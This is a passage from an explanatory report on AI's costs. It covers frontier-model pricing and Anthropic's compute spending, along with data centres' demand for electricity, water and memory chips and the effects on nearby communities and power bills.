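|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 |

Sacra points out that this bill covers more than serving customers, so the ratio is not a gross margin. But if all of Anthropic's computing came to 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, the computing that served customers can't have come to more than that.

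Serving customers may have other costs. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly object in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) that the company doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them. The ratio's rise in early 2026 also doesn't prove that each task became cheaper to run, because the ratio would rise if Anthropic charged more, used its chips more fully or devoted less of its computing to training.

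Whether these companies are really profitable depends partly on how long a model stays competitive. Suppose a model costs $8 billion to develop and brings in $2 billion a quarter after running costs. It pays for itself in a year, but if a rival's model replaces it after six months, its owner loses $4 billion. People who see AI as immature tend to treat training as an investment, but if companies have to replace their models every few months to keep their customers, training is more like a running cost, and the price of the service should cover it.

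If an existing model can do a job, the company has already paid to train it, so training doesn't affect the cost of the next answer. The cost of serving customers is therefore the right measure of AI's unit cost. The full accounts, which include training, show whether companies can afford to keep improving the best models.

### Prices in the second half of 2026

The comparisons at fixed scores end in late 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives a newer estimate of algorithmic progress, about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. But the estimate pools older results, including those of Gundlach and his co-authors, so it can't show whether the trend continued. Evidence from the second half of 2026 comes mainly from list prices and company accounts, and it is less encouraging.

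Prices per token for some of the best models have risen. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's post updated in July, found that Google's prices were tripling each year and that OpenAI's flagship had become more expensive after several cuts, while Anthropic had reduced the price of its most powerful models. A million tokens of output cost $12 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, $25 from Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 from GPT-5.5. Tunguz thinks companies raise prices when they need cash. But each model was usually more capable than its predecessor, so these prices are evidence about the cost of frontier models, not the price of a fixed task.

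Anthropic's customers did get some price cuts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue would otherwise have been about $17.6 billion, so the average cut was roughly 3% in three months. If prices were falling fivefold a year, they would drop 33% every three months.

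The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the accounts don't include improvements in what customers get for their money. If a new model has the same price per token but needs half as many tokens to fix a bug, the price of fixing the bug has halved, but Anthropic would not record that as a price reduction.

Computing became more expensive for buyers who needed it quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, about half of its total computing bill. Anthropic said this capacity cost significantly more than similar capacity under its long-term contracts, and named it as one of two main reasons for its operating loss. The other was a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about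 $1.4 billion. The company expects to replace the short-term computing with cheaper capacity as its own data centres open.

The cost of frontier AI has therefore probably kept rising. In September, GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000. Better models may also have kept making the same task cheaper, but scarce computing would have slowed that decline, and the available prices aren't enough to measure by how much.

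### How the pace compares with earlier technologies

Even the lower estimates for 2024 and 2025 are much faster than most earlier falls in cost.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost or price | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Steam power, 1760–1910 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| Typical technology with a long cost record | 6% | 11 years |
| AI chips, for the same computing | 30% | 23 months |
| Integrated circuits, 1962–1968 | 40% | 16 months |
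| AI, for the same test score | 80% to 90% | 4 to 5 months |

The AI figure covers only nineteen months, while the steam figure covers 150 years. A short record that happens to include a big improvement can make almost any technology seem to improve quickly. Watt's engine halved the coal use of the best steam engines within a few years, but engineers took decades to halve it again.

By Farmer and Lafond's formula, the expected squared error of a five-year forecast is about 2.1 times as large with nineteen months of data as with five years of data, so the typical error is about 44% larger. The difference is probably greater than that, since fast-improving technologies tend to have erratic costs.

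The causes of the fall in AI prices may not last equally long. Chips have been getting cheaper for sixty years, but the large gains from new ways of training and running language models are only a few years old. If better chips were the only source of savings and kept cutting costs by 30% a year, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $17 in 2031. If the price instead fell fivefold every year, it would cost about 3 cents.

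## AI's demand for electricity, water and chips

People who share a power grid, water supply or memory-chip market with a data centre can be worse off even if AI keeps getting cheaper for its customers. Estimates of how much they will lose depend on forecasts, and forecasts of computing's energy use have often been badly wrong.

### The forecast that computing would need half the grid

In May 1999, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", in which Peter Huber and Mark Mills said that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal (reprinted in Mills and Lovins, 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). They calculated that at least 100 million devices on the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 8% of US electricity, and that other computers and chips brought the total to 13% (quoted in American Scientist's *The Computer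 and the Dynamo*). They thought it reasonable to expect the share to reach half within a decade.

Their figures average 2,900 kilowatt-hours per device, about what a 1,000-watt machine uses if it runs for eight hours a day. Jonathan Koomey, an energy analyst at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared Mills's assumptions with measurements. His *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000) reports that Mills assumed a PC and monitor drew 1,000 watts, when they drew 150 to 200. Correcting such errors reduced the estimate for the internet to about an eighth of the original. All office, telecoms and network equipment together used about 3% of US electricity, including the electricity needed to manufacture it.

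National statistics supported the same conclusion. Electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year in the decade before 1995 but by 2.1% a year since, while millions of people were going online. Koomey also noted that Mills's sponsor was an offshoot of a coal industry association.

Data centres used about 2% of US electricity by 2010, according to NASEO (2026), which represents state energy officials. This figure excludes PCs and phones. Even in 2024, computing of every kind used only about 6% of the world's electricity, Koomey (2026) reports in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*.

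### Why demand stayed flat and then rose

In 2020, Eric Masanet and several co-authors, including Koomey, published a global estimate of data centres' electricity use in *Science*. According to Axios' *Study* (2020), they found that electricity use grew by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, to 205 terawatt-hours (205 billion kilowatt-hours). The amount of computing done in data centres grew by 550%, so the electricity needed for each unit of computing fell by about 84%.

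Processors had become more efficient, and new software let one server do the work of several half-idle ones. Companies also moved their computing from small server rooms to very large data centres with better cooling. The saving from that move is hard to repeat. A server room that uses 60 watts on cooling and other overheads for every 100 watts of computing can cut its total use by a quarter if it gets the overhead down to 20 watts. Google's overhead is now about 10 watts, so eliminating it entirely would save only another 9%.

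Then companies began buying servers for AI. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) counts 16.3 million servers in American data centres in 2018, almost all of them conventional. By 2024 there were 30.9 million, including 4.2 million with specialised AI chips. Eight H100 chips in one server can draw 5,600 watts, while a conventional server typically uses a few hundred. According to Koomey, data centres' share of US electricity rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023. The alarm in 1999 was false, but this rise shows that such alarms are not always false.

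### The model that emitted as much as five cars

In 2019, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated that developing one language model could emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel. This became the best-known estimate of AI's own footprint, but news reports often misattributed the emissions to training a model. The figure was for an automated search through thousands of possible designs. In the same paper, they estimated that a single training run of a large transformer emitted about 87 kilograms.

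Google had run the search, and in 2021 David Patterson and colleagues there put its real emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than Strubell's team had estimated. The search had tested designs on a small version of the task, which explained a factor of almost 19. A further factor of nearly 5 came from Google's chips and data centres, which were more efficient than the average ones Strubell's team had assumed and ran on cleaner electricity.

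But Patterson's paper also estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, and Meta later reported 8,930 tonnes for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. Training the biggest models soon emitted more than 284 tonnes, even though that figure was far too high for the model it described.

### How much electricity data centres use now

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.5% of all electricity and 17% more than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 analysis by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA expected the total for all data centres to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. In November it raised that forecast to roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030,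 IEA warns* (2026).

*CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) gives the agency's carbon forecast. If the carbon and electricity forecasts both start from 2025, electricity use roughly doubles while emissions rise by 70%, so emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by about 15%.

The IEA also estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If AI data centres used 50% more electricity over a year, they must have done the equivalent of at least 15 times as much work. Some of that work was new and more demanding, so the number of requests may have grown more slowly. If cheaper AI caused the extra use, this is the strongest form of the rebound effect, in which efficiency gains increase total electricity use.

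The American figures are higher and less certain. Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab estimate that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8%, with a range from 521 to 843. That central figure is about 65% of the IEA's forecast for the whole world, but the United States has only about half of the world's data-centre capacity, so at least one of the two forecasts is probably well off.

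Both organisations multiply the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship by the power each one draws. The Berkeley forecast is most sensitive to how much of their capacity chips use when answering users. Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts at full load and 2 when idle, and runs at 20% of capacity on average. If power rises in a straight line between idle and full load, the server averages 3.6 kilowatts. If it instead draws 3 kilowatts when idle and runs at 30% of capacity, it averages 5.1. Changing those two assumptions raises the national forecast for 2030 by 21%, with the same number of servers.

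Requests for grid connections make demand look larger still. Data centres that use 649 terawatt-hours a year draw 74 gigawatts on average. But they use only about half of their connection capacity on average, so they would need 148 gigawatts of connections. Koomey warns that developers may also ask several utilities for power when they intend to build only once. Levy (2025) reported for the Associated Press that some utilities expected to need two or three times more electricity within a few years, and officials wondered whether to believe them. The consultancy Grid Strategies found that utilities may be overstating data-centre demand by as much as 40%, according to Canary Media.

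In Ohio, much of this demand disappeared when developers had to commit money. In 2025 the state let the utility AEP Ohio charge large new data centres for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. Requests in its queue then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

### What one question uses

For years, outsiders could only estimate how much energy a chatbot used to answer a prompt, and their estimates for similar tasks differed by a factor of ten. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from Google's own data centres. The median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television, down from 33 times that amount a year earlier.

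The estimate depends heavily on what a company counts. Counting mainly the energy used by active AI chips gives only 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt. The rest of the energy in the broader estimate went to ordinary processors, machines kept idle in case of a surge in demand, and cooling. The other companies' figures are hard to compare with Google's.

| Company and unit | Energy | Water | What the figure covers |
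|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 watt-hours | 0.26 millilitres | Answering the prompt, with idle machines and cooling |
| OpenAI, average ChatGPT prompt | 0.34 watt-hours | 0.3 millilitres | Not explained |
| Mistral, 400-token answer | Not given | 45 millilitres | A life-cycle assessment, with a wider scope |

Google's figure leaves out training, users' devices and the networks that connect them to the data centre. Google also lowers its carbon figure to account for the clean energy it buys. Even so, ordinary chatting uses little electricity. Someone who sends 50 such prompts a day uses about 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year, little more than charging a phone uses in a year.

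*The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) argues that small figures like these can mislead because so many people use AI. It calculates that ChatGPT's prompts, at 0.3 watt-hours each, use 750 megawatt-hours a day. That is about 0.27 terawatt-hours a year, or less than 0.1% of what all data centres use. Even at that volume, short questions can't account for AI's demand. Most of it must come from training, from products such as search that run AI in the background, and from much heavier requests.

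The median energy use per request doesn't show how much energy the heaviest requests use. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) criticises companies for publishing a figure for one typical query, which hides how energy use grows with the length of the answer. The IEA says that making videos, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If 99 requests in 100 use 0.3 watt-hours each and the other uses 60, the median is 0.3, but the average is about three times as high and the single heavy request uses two-thirds of the energy. No major company has published how its energy use is divided between light and heavy requests.

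### Water

Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, and power stations evaporate more to make their electricity. Berkeley Lab estimated in 2024 that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023 and about 800 billion through the electricity they used. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres for the median Gemini text prompt covers only direct use. At the national ratio, the total would be about 3 millilitres, still less than a teaspoon.

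Data centres' direct water use is also modest at the national level. Public water systems in the United States supply roughly 150 billion litres a day, and data centres directly use less than half that amount in a year.

But water is expensive to move, so a town can't use another region's surplus. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The city had gone to court to keep earlier figures secret before agreeing to release them. Operators can use far less water by circulating it in closed loops and cooling it with fans or refrigeration, but that usually takes more electricity. A company that advertises low water use may therefore be drawing more power from the grid.

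### Gas turbines and the people downwind

Developers who can't wait years for a grid connection are installing their own gas turbines. A third of planned American data centres would have power on site, mostly from gas, according to a study by the research firm Cleanview cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Many of these projects may never be built. The IEA found that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of those it tracked. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030, mostly in the United States.

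An isolated site needs spare turbines in case some fail. The IEA calculates that it has to install 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. Small turbines also tend to waste more fuel than a large modern power station. They emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles, at ground level near the data centre instead of through a tall stack elsewhere.

Elon Musk's company xAI put dozens of turbines beside its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, close to mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had heavy industry. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35, none of which had an air permit. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The city tested the air in June and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, which did not include ozone. The county then issued a permit for 15 turbines.

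*The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the largest estimate of the harm to health. It forecasts data centres' electricity use, estimates the pollutants that power stations, backup generators and chip factories would emit, and uses a US government model to estimate where the pollution would travel. It concludes that American data centres could cause about 1,300 premature deaths in 2030 and health damage worth more than $20 billion a year. The damage per household could be 200 times as high in the worst-affected places as in the least affected.

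The $20 billion estimate is a projection from a high forecast of demand, and most of it is the value the government assigns to avoiding a death. Cleaner power stations would reduce the damage, while wider use of on-site turbines could increase it. Dividing $20 billion by Berkeley's central forecast of 649 terawatt-hours gives about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly a third of what American factories pay for electricity. At that rate, a text prompt to Gemini would cause less than a thousandth of a cent of damage. As with the coal plants of the 1950s, the damage is serious only in total, and the people who breathe the pollution have no say in how many prompts others send.

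### Who pays for the extra power

Data centres can raise or lower their neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the existing equipment can supply them, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend an extra $400 million a year on new lines and power stations, and all customers share the cost, the charge rises to 11.7 cents.

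Until recently, growing demand more often went with lower electricity prices. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in American states where demand grew more. This may be partly because data centres choose states with cheap power. But many grids did have spare capacity, and the IEA agrees that steady demand can lower prices where supply is plentiful.

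PJM, the grid operator for about 65 million people in 13 states and for the data centres of northern Virginia, has run short of spare capacity. It pays power stations to be available when demand peaks, at prices set by auction. These payments rose from $2.2 billion for the year beginning in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the next. PJM's independent monitor reran the auction without data centres and attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to them. In New Jersey, household bills rose by 17% to 20% in June 2025, which state regulators blamed mainly on the auction.

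A small increase in demand can have such a large effect because every power station receives the same price. If customers need 100 units at $1 each, they pay $100. If data centres need another 5 and the price rises to $3, the original customers pay $300 and the data centres only $15. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing power stations. A high price should eventually lead someone to build new ones, but until they open, households pay more for the same electricity.

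Some of the demand in the monitor's calculation came from data centres that did not yet exist. Households can therefore pay for forecast demand even if the forecast is wrong, and may also have to pay for lines built to serve a data centre that closes early. Rules like Ohio's put more of that risk on the developers.

### Memory chips, transformers and turbines

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips so that data can move in and out very quickly. A gigabyte of it takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A leading AI processor will soon have more than 1,000 gigabytes, which takes enough silicon for about 3,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory, or about 375 phones with 8 gigabytes each. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply of both kinds.

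As the manufacturers switched to the more profitable product, the price of memory rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. The shortage made cheap smartphones scarce and raised computer prices. Gartner forecast in February 2026 that PCs would cost 17% more that year than in 2025 and shipments would fall by about 10%. The 16-gigabyte version of the Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer popular with schools and hobbyists, went from $120 to $205 in about two months.

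Power equipment is scarce too. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and a buyer may now wait about five years for one. Large transformers take two to three years. Data-centre developers can usually outbid a rural utility or a country trying to end its blackouts, because delays cost them much more. Factories, heat pumps and electric cars also add to these shortages because they need bigger grids.

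This burden differs from pollution in two ways. Memory makers gain much of what phone buyers lose, whereas nobody gains from a child's asthma. High prices also give manufacturers a reason to expand. But a new memory factory takes about two years to start operating, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Families who need a cheap laptop before then bear the cost, much as users of other timber products did while the railways were buying ties.

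### The energy that AI might save

AI can also reduce energy use. In 2016, Google said that a system from its subsidiary DeepMind had cut the energy used to cool a data centre by 40%. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories and power grids more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, more than three times what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030.

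The comparison makes AI look better than it should, because much of the energy saved would be fuel, and generating a terawatt-hour of electricity often takes two or more terawatt-hours of fuel. The saving also depends on companies overcoming obstacles such as a lack of skilled staff, scattered data and old, unconnected equipment. Many of these uses need only small, specialised models, so firms could get much of the saving without the data centres now under construction.

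According to the same analysis, faster economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1% to 4% by 2035. That could cancel all of the 3% saving, although people would be richer. The IEA thinks energy policy and energy technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will. It expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, twice as much as now but only about 2% of emissions from electricity.
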